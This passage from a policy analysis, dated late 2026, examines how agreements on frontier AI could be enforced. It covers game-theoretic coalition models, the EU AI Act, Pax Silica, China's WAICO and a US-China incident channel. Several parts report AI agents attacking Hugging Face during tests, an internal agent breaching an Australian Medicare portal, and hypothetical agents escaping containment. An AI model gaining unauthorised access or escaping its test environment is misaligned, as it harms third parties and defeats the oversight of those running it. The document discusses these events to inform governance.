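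Downs and colleagues look at an agreement's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. In their numerical example, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without a treaty. If one cheats, the other suspends the treaty. The threat of a two-period suspension is enough to sustain a tariff cut of 5 per cent. Even the threat of permanent suspension cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty as cuts deepen. The exact figures depend on the functions they chose, but the pattern holds whenever temptation grows in this way.

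Trade supports the argument made by Downs and colleagues. Under the old world trade rules, a country could block a ruling against itself. When governments agreed to much deeper liberalisation in the 1990s, they also allowed retaliation unless every member objected. Arms control fits their argument less well. The treaties that removed medium-range missiles from Europe and cut strategic warheads at the end of the Cold War were deep but made no provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so the cuts may have required less of it than they seemed to. They may be right, but their theory is hard to test because nobody can observe what a state would have done without a treaty. A defender of the theory can always argue that a treaty that seems to contradict it was shallow.

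Most promises about frontier AI are easy to keep. In June the G7 leaders asked their finance ministers to "further discuss" it, and by October the ministers were planning exercises. They complied fully, but they would probably have done this anyway. The common risk thresholds planned in Seoul in 2024 would have been harder for governments to deliver, and the summits never produced them. This failure fits both theories, since circumstances had changed by the next summit and governments faced no penalty.

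### Why voluntary groups tend to stay small

There is no world government to make a state join an agreement or stay in it, so an agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning each member must do better by staying than by leaving. Barrett (1994) modelled this condition in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* and concluded that such agreements can achieve little when many countries share a problem.

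In an example with invented numbers, ten identical states can each take a safety precaution, such as making their AI companies isolate dangerous models during tests. A state that takes the precaution loses 3.5 units and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1 unit. No state would act alone, because it would lose 3.5 to gain 1. If *k* states act together, each of them gains a net *k* − 3.5 and each of the others gains *k*.

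| States taking the precaution | Gain to each of them | Gain to each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 9 |
| 10 | 6.5 | None left |

Three states would lose by taking the precaution together, so a group needs at least four. None of the four wants to leave, because the other three would then stop taking the precaution and the leaver's gain would fall from 0.5 to zero. No fifth state wants to join, because it gets 4 by staying out and would get only 1.5 inside. So the group stays at four, and each member gains less than each state outside it.

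All ten states would be better off if everyone joined, with each gaining 6.5. But a group of ten is unstable, because a state that leaves saves 3.5 and loses only the benefit of its own precaution, which is 1. The other nine still gain by continuing, so the leaver gets 9. The stable group has four members and produces a total gain of 26 across the ten states, compared with 65 if all of them acted.

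The stable group has four members because of the cost assumed for the precaution. At a cost of 6.5, it would have seven members, but full cooperation would then be worth only 3.5 to each state. Other assumptions produce smaller groups. In a simple climate model in *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015), ten identical countries split into five pairs. In the standard model described in *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024), at most three countries join. Harstad also notes that shallow agreements can attract more members. This matches the AI summits, whose texts gained signatories as they lost detail on security.

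Cooperation looks easier if the states meet every year. If all ten take the precaution and agree to stop for good once anyone cheats, a state that cheats gets 9 once and nothing afterwards, while one that complies gets 6.5 every year. Complying is better for a government that values next year's gain at more than about 28 per cent of this year's. But the threat is hard to believe, because after one state had cheated, the other nine could each gain 5.5 a year by carrying on without it and would be tempted to forgive or ignore the breach. In his own repeated model, Barrett counts only threats that the punishers would not later agree to drop, and he still finds that agreements achieve little.

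### Adding a penalty for outsiders

Nordhaus's solution is to penalize states that stay out. In the ten-state example, a state outside a group of nine gets 9 and would get 6.5 by joining. If the members can impose a loss of more than 2.5 on outsiders, joining becomes the better choice. A loss of 3 leaves the outsider with 6. With the same penalty, a fifth state would also choose to join the first four, then a sixth, and so on until all ten are members and none wants to leave.

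Nordhaus designed his club for climate policy. Members would all put a price on carbon dioxide of, say, $25 a tonne and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He calculated that a fairly low tariff would attract many countries as long as the carbon price was no higher than $50 a tonne. He calls the tariff an external penalty because it has nothing to do with emissions, so members can punish an outsider without polluting more, which would also hurt themselves.

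The penalty must also do little harm to the members that impose it, or they will hesitate to use it. Nordhaus argues in *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding* (Issues in Science and Technology) that tariffs work unusually well because they can benefit the country that imposes them, while most sanctions hurt both sides.

The ten-state example assumes that states are identical, that each precaution helps everyone equally, that everyone can see who takes it, and that outsiders gain only safety they didn't help provide. None of these assumptions holds for frontier AI, and the differences don't all affect enforcement in the same direction.

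Most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, so four governments without such companies could form a stable group that reduced the danger very little. But a state with a lot to lose may act without any agreement. If the United States valued its own precaution at 4 instead of 1, it would take that precaution regardless of what other states did.

Some AI risks may also depend on the least careful developer. Suppose nobody is safer until all ten states take the precaution, because one careless company is enough to release a dangerous agent. A state that left the group would then lose the full 6.5, so no state would want to free-ride, and all ten could cooperate without the threat of a penalty. But each would need to be confident that the other nine were doing their part, so the group would need verification more than punishment.

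Rivalry makes cooperation harder because a state that refuses to slow down may gain a commercial or military lead over those that do. If that lead were worth 2, the penalty in the example would have to exceed 4.5. Secrecy adds to the temptation. Harstad points out that a government that cheats can expect the others to keep their promises until they notice. Precautions inside a company's test environment are hard to see from abroad. Governments also have to make companies take most of these precautions, which requires domestic law.

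### What could a group withhold?

An AI club could in principle use tariffs too, but discussions at Evian were about AI itself. A group could withhold models, the chips that train and run them, or safety test results.

**Models.** An outsider that loses access to the best model can switch to the best available substitute, so it loses only the difference between the two. Hugging Face defended itself in July with a Chinese model, so that difference may sometimes be small. Unlike a tariff, withholding models also costs the seller revenue. The firms that lose access may be hospitals or power companies that wanted to use the model to repair their systems. Attackers would then gain, and members may suffer from the disruption too.

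Chips are harder to replace than models because very few firms can make the most advanced ones. But no single closed group controls the supply. The American company Nvidia designs many of the chips, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Taiwan belongs to neither the G7 nor the Five Country Ministerial, and the Netherlands takes part in the G7 only through the EU. The United States can put pressure on foreign suppliers through its export rules, but it does so under its own authority rather than through a group decision.

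Britain's AI Security Institute has test results that few other governments could produce, and it could share them only with partners. Withholding them would be a weak penalty, because most outsiders have never received them. It could also backfire, since attackers may use a country that does not know about a dangerous flaw as a base for attacking everyone else.

Individual states and companies hold these levers, and the United States has the strongest. In a club built on American models, Washington could discipline Britain or Japan by cutting off their access, but they could not discipline the United States, which would lose nothing comparable if they shut it out. This seriously weakens any comparison with Nordhaus's club, where every large economy can charge tariffs on every other. The United States would have to accept the rules voluntarily, even though its companies build most of the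 models that cause concern.

The "trusted partners" scheme discussed at Evian resembled a club because it would have made access a benefit of membership. As far as outsiders know, the diplomats did not make that access conditional on safety rules for the partners' own developers. Without such a condition, a club can reward allies but does not reduce the risk from the models they build.

Restricting access can also weaken a government's leverage. The American restriction in June gave allies a clear reason to reduce their dependence on the United States. The European Commission had already announced plans for AI "gigafactories" and large computing centres, and had proposed laws to support European cloud, AI and chip companies, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Critics consider Europe years behind, so American leverage will probably last for some time. But each abrupt restriction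 strengthens the case for building or buying an alternative, and partners may share less about their own weaknesses with a government that might cut them off.

### The Security Council's power and its limits

The UN Security Council can bind states that never agreed to a rule. If it finds a threat to international peace, it can order every state to cut trade and financial ties with an offender, and it can authorise military force.

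The UN Security Council can make general rules for all states. In 2004 it required them to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of terrorists and other non-state groups. A similar resolution could oblige governments to make AI companies report serious incidents, and it would not need ratification.

Such a resolution is most likely to fail with the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for frontier AI, because each can veto both the rule itself and any later penalty for breaking it. Even if both accepted a rule, the Council could punish almost any country except them. Both might still want a rule that kept dangerous models away from terrorists, since it would restrict them less than a limit on their own companies.

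### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, wrote the first binding international treaty on AI and opened it for signature in September 2024. According to a Council of Europe leaflet, the treaty has 21 signatories, including all the G7 members. It therefore appears to address the weakness of communiqués.

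The Council of Europe's AI convention was still not in force two years after it opened for signature. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. By September 2026 only the EU had ratified it, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). The EU did so on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026), but it is not a member state, so its ratification does not count towards those three. American ratification seems unlikely while President Trump rejects any global scheme for AI.

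A state that has signed a treaty must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, even before it ratifies. But the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, cited in Portfolio, calls the convention "expressive hard law" because it has the form of a binding treaty, though its institutions have not begun to work. Governments can claim credit for supporting it without yet having to change much at home.

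Even in force, the convention would do little about the risks that ministers discussed in Sydney. Under its national security exemption, which SecurityWeek quotes, a party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to activities in the life of an AI system "related to the protection of its national security interests". Those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a blanket exemption. The words "related to" are broad, and each government would at first decide what they cover. The convention also excludes national defence entirely.

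The rest of the Council of Europe (2024) treaty is also loose. It requires parties to take measures that are "graduated and differentiated as may be necessary" according to how severe and likely the harm is, and governments can reasonably disagree about what that means. They also have considerable freedom in how they deal with private companies, which build nearly all frontier models. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) expects the exemptions for security and for most private activity to limit the treaty's effect.

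The Council of Europe's AI treaty contains no specific penalties, as DataGuidance's *CoE Convention on AI* (2024) notes. Once the treaty is in force, a conference of the parties will interpret it and monitor how governments apply it, but the conference will not be a court or be able to impose sanctions. It could still embarrass governments and gradually make the treaty's vague duties more precise. That would help with discrimination or unfair automated decisions, which are closer to the treaty's purpose than model theft or AI-assisted attacks.

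### What the EU can make companies do

The EU AI Act is the only law discussed here that combines binding duties, official checks and fines for frontier developers. Neither a ministerial meeting nor a broad forum produced it. The 27 EU countries share a legislature and courts, which no G7 meeting or AI summit can provide.

The Act also has a national security exemption, but a narrower one. According to the EU's legal text on the Council of Europe convention, reproduced by EU Monitor, the exemption covers AI systems used "exclusively for national security purposes", whoever carries out the activity. The Act itself also exempts systems used exclusively for military or defence purposes. The Act therefore does not apply to a system that a company builds only for an intelligence agency. A general-purpose model sold to the public is not exempt just because a spy agency also uses it or criminals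 might use it to threaten national security.

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those that pose "systemic risks". Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live* lists large-scale chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyber offences and loss of human control among these risks, so the list overlaps heavily with the one the G7's digital ministers discussed in October. The developer of such a model must:

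- test it, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office;
- protect the model and its equipment against theft and attack.

The duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Through the AI Office, it can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. If necessary, it can restrict a model or order the developer to withdraw it from the EU market. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of 60 independent experts helps it evaluate risks. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, so it is too early to know how firmly it will use them against a large American company.

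The Act also generally does not cover research and testing before a company puts a model on the market, and the incidents of 2026 occurred at that stage. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and the agent that entered the Australian portal was an internal model. Lawyers could argue about whether the Act would cover such conduct if the same model were later sold, but the most worrying behaviour may appear before the Act's duties clearly begin.

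The EU's leverage comes mainly from its large market, which gives developers that want European customers a strong reason to comply. But a company can keep its most capable model out of Europe, which leaves the Commission with little leverage over it and European defenders without a useful tool. When the EU was asking for access to Mythos in June, Anthropic was not yet offering the model in Europe, so it would have been hard for the EU to threaten the company with losing that market.

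### Enforcement as it stands in December 2026

| Text or body | Binding | Precise | Verified | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 and Five Country communiqués | No | Rarely | No | None beyond lost goodwill |
| AI summit declarations | No | Rarely | No | None beyond criticism |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | No | They set no rules | The panel studies evidence but cannot inspect | None |
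| Security Council resolution on frontier AI | It would be, but none exists | Depends on the text | Depends on the text | Possible, subject to the veto |
| Council of Europe convention | On parties, once in force | Mostly not | Review by a conference of the parties | None specified |
| EU AI Act | Yes, on companies | Partly | Yes, by the AI Office | Fines and withdrawal from the market |

Neither closed ministerial groups nor broad forums can currently punish a government for breaking a promise about frontier AI. The Security Council has the most legal power but is the least likely to use it against the leading AI states. Closed groups lack that power, but some of their members control things that other states and companies want.

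Non-binding agreements can sometimes gain force. The Financial Action Task Force, whose standards against money laundering are not a treaty, puts pressure on countries by publicly listing those that fall short. Nuclear inspections show that outsiders can check some promises on site. No AI forum has a comparable public list or inspection system, and critics complained of similar gaps in the Paris Call, a voluntary 2018 declaration on cyber security.

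A closed group could avoid part of the problem by agreeing on a rule that each member then puts into its own law. National regulators and courts would enforce the rule against companies, so the communiqué would not need legal force. If the United States took part, the rule would reach most of the leading developers outside China. The other G7 members could do the same without the United States by making compliance a condition of access to their markets, as the EU does, but they would run the same risk of losing access to the models. None of the 2026 communiqués commits its signatories to pass such a law.

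## What is gained and lost by excluding rivals?

China is the hardest country to place in any arrangement on frontier AI. Its companies are the closest competitors of American ones, so an agreement without China leaves out much of the danger. American and allied officials also suspect it of wanting to steal their technology, so they would say much less with its ministers in the room. At Bletchley, Britain invited China to one session but not the other. Since then the United States has built a coalition without China, China has founded an organisation that no G7 country has joined, and the two governments have opened direct talks.

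### The case for leaving China out

The simplest reason to exclude rivals is secrecy. Ministers cannot usefully discuss how to stop a foreign intelligence service from copying a model's weights if that service's government is listening. Britain and Canada plan to use Five Eyes channels for sensitive AI reports, but those channels would be no help in a group that included China, because the agencies that supply the intelligence would not release it to Beijing.

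A rival can also block a text. Under a consensus rule, China could withhold its agreement until it got something unrelated, such as looser limits on chip exports. The other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, have had similar trouble with Russia.

Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state for economic affairs, argues that smaller groups can move faster. He started Pax Silica, a US-led coalition to secure the supplies that AI depends on, because he wanted a nimbler structure than the G7 or the G20, according to ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026). He also told the Financial Times that Pax Silica would help shape an American alternative to the UN's Global Digital Compact, as XYZ's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica* reports. He thinks the Compact's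 emphasis on "digital sovereignty" could push countries to pay for inefficient copies of what others already have.

The G7 already excludes China, so its delays cannot come from Chinese objections. Leaving out rivals removes one source of delay but not others, such as disagreements over regulation between the United States and its allies.

Supporters of exclusion also want to preserve America's technical lead. Dario Amodei's reported proposal to the G7 leaders at Evian for a chip trade without China would serve this aim. According to The Indian Express, he also wanted the participating countries to cooperate on intelligence and against AI-assisted cyber attacks and bioterrorism. Sam Altman's proposal at the same summit sounded more open. He called for an international forum to establish "globally accepted standards for testing" and provide impartial analysis of risks. But he also said democratic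 governments should decide how to govern AI, so it is unclear what place he saw for China.

Amodei's company competes with Chinese developers and would gain commercially if they had fewer chips. That interest is a reason to examine his argument carefully, but doesn't refute it. His later proposal to the Security Council for narrow agreements that every country can support suggests he wants to include China in some agreements while excluding it from the chip trade.

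Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, says that attackers are using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyber attacks and that the best protection is for American laboratories to stay ahead, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A lead could also help with safety, because a government whose rivals are two years behind can more easily delay a model for more tests than one whose rivals are two months behind. But the leader has to be willing to use its advantage in this way, and President Trump's summary was "whoever wins SI wins", as Frudd (2026) reported in *Bessent*. SI, short for super intelligence, is his administration's name for AI.

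Members of a group also get to set its standards. In November 2024, testing institutes from nine countries and the European Commission held the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. China was absent. Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic leader of the US Senate, said in a recorded message that the Chinese Communist Party must not get to "write the rules of the road", TIME reported. Support for excluding China from such groups therefore extends beyond the Republican Party.

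### The case for letting China in

Chinese officials argue mainly from principle. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and said countries should not draw ideological lines or form "exclusive groupings" (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). In July, President Xi Jinping asked for fairer international rules on AI and criticised governments that stretch the idea of national security too far (The Business Times, *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club*). China would benefit if other governments accepted this criticism, since the United States justifies its chip restrictions on national security grounds.

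The stronger argument against excluding China does not depend on its motives. Members of a closed group fear a severe incident, and a developer outside the group can cause one. If an agent escaped from a test at a Chinese company and attacked a hospital in France, the G7 countries could not have prevented it by isolating their own agents, however carefully they did so.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose two states each face a 10 per cent chance of causing a severe incident in any year, and the two chances are independent. Precautions cut a state's chance to 2 per cent. The chance of at least one incident is 1 minus the chance that both states avoid one:

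- If neither acts, it is 1 − 0.90 × 0.90, or 19 per cent.
- If one acts, it is 1 − 0.98 × 0.90, or 11.8 per cent.
- If both act, it is 1 − 0.98 × 0.98, or about 4 per cent.

The careful state achieves only about half of the possible risk reduction by acting alone. Most of the remaining risk comes from the other state, which the careful state cannot remove through further effort at home.

The last state matters less when there are ten such states. The table also includes ten states that together pose the same risk as the original pair. Each has a chance of about 2.1 per cent, which precautions again cut to a fifth.

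| States and yearly chance for each | Nobody acts | All but one act | All act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two states, 10% | 19% | 11.8% | 4.0% |
| Ten states, 10% | 65% | 25% | 18% |
| Ten states, 2.1% | 19% | 5.7% | 4.1% |

Among ten states with a 10 per cent chance each, persuading the tenth to act removes about a quarter of the remaining risk. In the pair, persuading the second state removes two-thirds. The bottom row is the fairest comparison because its starting risk is 19 per cent, the same as the pair's. Leaving one state out in that row adds 1.6 percentage points of risk, compared with 7.8 in the pair.

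Including rivals matters most when a few states hold most of the capability. Frontier AI is close to this case, since most leading developers are in the United States or China. Russia and Iran have no developers at the same level, so leaving them out adds much less to the risk of an accident than leaving out either of those two would, although their hackers could still misuse other countries' models.

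The example assumes that exclusion does not change how the excluded state behaves. Its companies might skip tests to catch up. If its yearly chance rose from 10 to a little over 17 per cent, the total would return to 19 per cent, cancelling the benefit of the other state's precautions. But a shortage of chips might stop it from building the most dangerous models. If its chance fell to 5 per cent, the total would be 6.9 per cent without any agreement. Supporters and critics of chip controls disagree largely about which of these effects is bigger, and nobody has reliable figures for either.

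Including China in a forum does not reduce the risk by itself either. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which required no precautions from anyone. To bring the risk near 4 per cent, both China and the United States would have to test and isolate their models properly. China could also do this without joining a forum, since its leaders presumably do not want runaway agents in their own power grids.

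### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Helberg signed the founding text of Pax Silica in December 2025 with representatives of Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), the State Department said it wanted to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could exploit that reliance as leverage, and that it was not trying to isolate any country. In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, the members call a reliable supply chain "indispensable to our mutual economic security".

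Pax Silica grew quickly. The European Commission joined in June 2026, as CNA's *EU joins US-led 'Pax Silica' on securing AI, chip supply chains* reported, and Germany, Greece and the Netherlands signed the same week. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. The coalition therefore brings together the governments that host Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, which neither the G7 nor the Five Country Ministerial does. Acting together, its members could restrict the supply of advanced chips far more tightly than any closed group of ministers.

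So far they have not bound themselves to do so. Bean reports complaints that the initiative is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it excludes Canada and Mexico. Canada's absence is odd for a coalition of trusted partners, because the United States shares some of its most sensitive intelligence with Canada.

On 15 November 2026, ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The State Department lists them as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Neither the EU nor any of its member states signed.

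The signatories agreed to protect both sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. They define sensitive technologies as goods, software, materials, knowledge and components that are essential to AI supply chains and could give "hostile actors" who acquired them a serious military, intelligence or economic advantage. Critical infrastructure covers ports, transport, communications and logistics, along with the energy and computer systems they need. The signatories also promise to coordinate against economic coercion and to cooperate in enforcing each country's own rules on access to these technologies. Tseng notes that the text does not name China.

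The declaration is about supply chains and protecting technology. It could help prevent model theft, because the definition of sensitive technologies is broad enough to include model weights. But the commitments the State Department describes do not require anyone to test a model, report a runaway agent or limit what a company may build. An American company could comply fully with the declaration and still release a model that helps terrorists make a virus.

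Later work may address model risks more directly. The signatories agreed to set up working groups, and one of the five that the State Department proposed would deal with AI security and resilience. Omran Sharaf, the Emirati official who wanted trusted partners to help shape American controls, attended the meeting and joined a discussion on securing models with the president of the cyber security company CrowdStrike. Participants also considered what the groups could deliver over the next six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026). It is too early to tell whether the security group will do more than exchange advice.

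### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement establishing it on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it has its headquarters. They promised to follow the purposes of the UN Charter and to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

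WAICO's founders include Brazil, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Russia and Venezuela. The Business Times noted that no G7 or EU country was among them. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes WAICO as an effort to shape governance outside the UN system, although Guterres attended the signing. Xi promised 5,000 AI training places over five years, apparently for developing countries.

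Signatories to the WAICO agreement had risen to 38 by late November, according to Klerk.ru, a Russian business site. Russia's government approved the agreement by a decree that took effect on 26 November. The members plan to exchange technology, coordinate national strategies, run joint research and education projects, and bring AI into industry and medicine. Poorer countries have good reason to want this, and Pax Silica offers little of it to governments without chips, minerals or data centres. But WAICO's programme includes little on dangerous models, so WAICO is not yet a Chinese counterpart to the security talks in the G7 or the Five Country Ministerial.

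Some members of WAICO want it to challenge American controls. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that an Iranian foreign ministry official demanded fair and affordable access to computing power and models at the organisation's first summit, in Beijing. He warned that technological restrictions and "unilateral coercive measures" would widen the gaps between countries.

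WAICO is some evidence that exclusion encourages rival institutions, but the order of events weakens that evidence. China proposed WAICO five months before the United States launched Pax Silica, so the proposal cannot have been a response to that coalition. It may have been a response to earlier exclusions, such as American chip controls and the network of testing institutes. China might also have founded an organisation based in Shanghai even if other governments had included it in all their groups, because hosting an institution brings influence over its agenda.

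WAICO is formally open to the countries that stayed out. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit* reports that China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, used an article before the November summit to invite the United States to join and to say the two countries could compete and cooperate at the same time. China risked little by inviting the United States, since the Trump administration opposes international governance of AI and was unlikely to accept.

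### The incident channel and the September dialogue

While building Pax Silica, the United States also negotiated with China directly. In Manhattan on 20 September, Bessent proposed that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents that could threaten national security (ABC News, *Bessent*, 2026). He wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world" (Sedensky, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). The negotiators kept chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026).

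Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days, and the White House published the results in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the two countries established a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed on a communication channel for incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

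The announcement left out details the channel would need to work. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each government would have to tell the other. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan.

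In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, several researchers suggest what could fill the gaps. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks an alert might be due when an AI agent gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The governments would have reported something like the Medicare breach under Triolo's threshold, but probably not under Chan's, because the agent does not seem to have caused serious harm.

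Triolo also points out that each government would first need a domestic system that requires large AI companies to report to it. Washington cannot warn Beijing about an incident it does not know about. OpenAI took about a month to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, so warnings could still arrive late even with a fast line between two capitals.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the talks should protect both countries from shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He also expected the governments to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that he also said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences.

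A warning channel alone mainly limits what happens after an incident, while exchanging testing methods could make an incident less likely. If a Chinese company's agent broke into an American port, a prompt warning from Beijing could stop Washington from treating an accident as an attack, but the agent would still have broken in. Better testing might have kept it from escaping, which corresponds to cutting the 10 per cent chance in the example.

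In mid-November the channel was not yet working, and officials still relied on direct contact between senior figures, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA.

### Shenzhen, and two accounts of one meeting

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had announced restrictions to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American AI chips in data centres outside China. Existing controls limited direct sales, but companies could get around them by renting computing power abroad. Beijing threatened countermeasures on 17 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

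The day after the meeting, Bessent said on American television that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither government put this in a written statement.

The Chinese account was more general. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, reported that Xi had called for closer coordination to guard against AI safety risks and to keep AI under human control. That wording is compatible with Bessent's but does not commit China's armed forces to anything specific.

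| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | People involved in all military decisions; no autonomous "major military actions" | AI "always remains under human control"; no specific military commitment |
| Safety | "Joint guardrails" and moderate regulation, according to Trump | Closer communication and coordination on risks |
| Chips | Bessent defended the new restrictions | Absent from the summary of the meeting; ministries objected separately |
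| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed in September to say "super intelligence" | Reports of Xi's words still refer to artificial intelligence |

Bessent's version contains two standards. A rule that people must take part in any military decision that uses AI would cover a drone choosing which vehicle to follow, while a rule limited to major actions might cover little beyond the launch of a large strike. Presidents Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the new understanding adds something only if it covers conventional forces.

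Both armed forces have reasons to prefer a loose interpretation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington research organisation, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before its opponents. Frudd reported that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Liao warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. A person would then approve each decision without exercising real judgment.

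Later reporting has not resolved these questions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, wrote on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The incident channel also remained vague after Shenzhen. The Straits Times reported that the two governments had agreed in principle to explore a notification mechanism, a weaker commitment than the one the White House announced in September. It is also unclear whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue by the November deadline.

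### Talking to a rival while excluding it

The events of November suggest that exclusion and direct talks can coexist, at least for a while. Within five days, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration, tightened its chip controls and discussed AI safety with Xi. China objected to the first two but welcomed Trump warmly and asked for more coordination on safety. Bessent leads the American talks with China, and his Treasury Department and the National Security Council also directed and wrote the new chip rule, according to *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg report in Mint.

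This was an easy test, though, because the talks had required little of either side. China could threaten countermeasures over chips without losing any benefit from an incident channel, since the channel did not yet work. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship could support. He said cooperation was harder because China was close enough behind the United States to believe it could catch up, according to VOA.

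A group that excludes rivals can still cooperate with them on some things more easily than on others. An alert that an agent has escaped need not reveal how the model works. Advice on isolating test systems could reduce the chance of another Hugging Face attack without making anyone's model more capable. Governments will probably be more reluctant to share detailed tests of cyber or biological skills, because a developer could use the same tests to train a more dangerous model.

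Limits on what companies may build would be even harder. Each government would want to know where the other kept its advanced chips and what it was training on them. American restrictions give Chinese companies a reason to hide that information, especially if they obtained the chips through a third country.

Even a simple alert requires some trust. A Chinese official who reports a runaway agent admits that a Chinese company lost control of it. Bessent has repeatedly called Chinese models dangerous, so that official might expect the United States to use the report to justify the next chip restriction. American officials might fear that China would study their alerts for weaknesses in American systems. Triolo thinks the channel could be useful even in tense periods but will last only if both governments protect sensitive information. They could promise, for example, not to use an alert to justify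 trade restrictions, though this would be hard to enforce.

Keeping chips out of the alert talks protected the channel from the negotiators' worst dispute. It also ruled out a possible bargain in which the United States would offer easier access to chips in return for better safety tests. Supporters of Amodei's approach would probably accept that loss, since selling the chips would reduce the American lead.

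The arrangement currently depends on Trump and Xi, who like to deal with each other in person. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they create institutions that can settle disputes without the presidents stepping in. Such institutions matter more for an incident channel than for most agreements, because an AI agent may do its damage in hours. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and their trade truce is due to expire on 10 January.

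## Who else is excluded, and who holds closed meetings to account?

Most governments outside the closed groups are not rivals to any country in AI. Of the UN's 193 members, 184 belong to neither the G7 nor the Five Country Ministerial. The EU represents 24 of these at the G7, which leaves 160 without regular representation in either group. They include China, Russia and Iran, but also Kenya, Peru and Bangladesh, whose banks and hospitals use much of the same software as those elsewhere.

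### The count of 118 countries

The best-known figure on exclusion comes from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group that Guterres set up in 2023. The group counted how many of seven non-UN AI initiatives each country had joined. Seven countries had joined all of them, and 118 had joined none.

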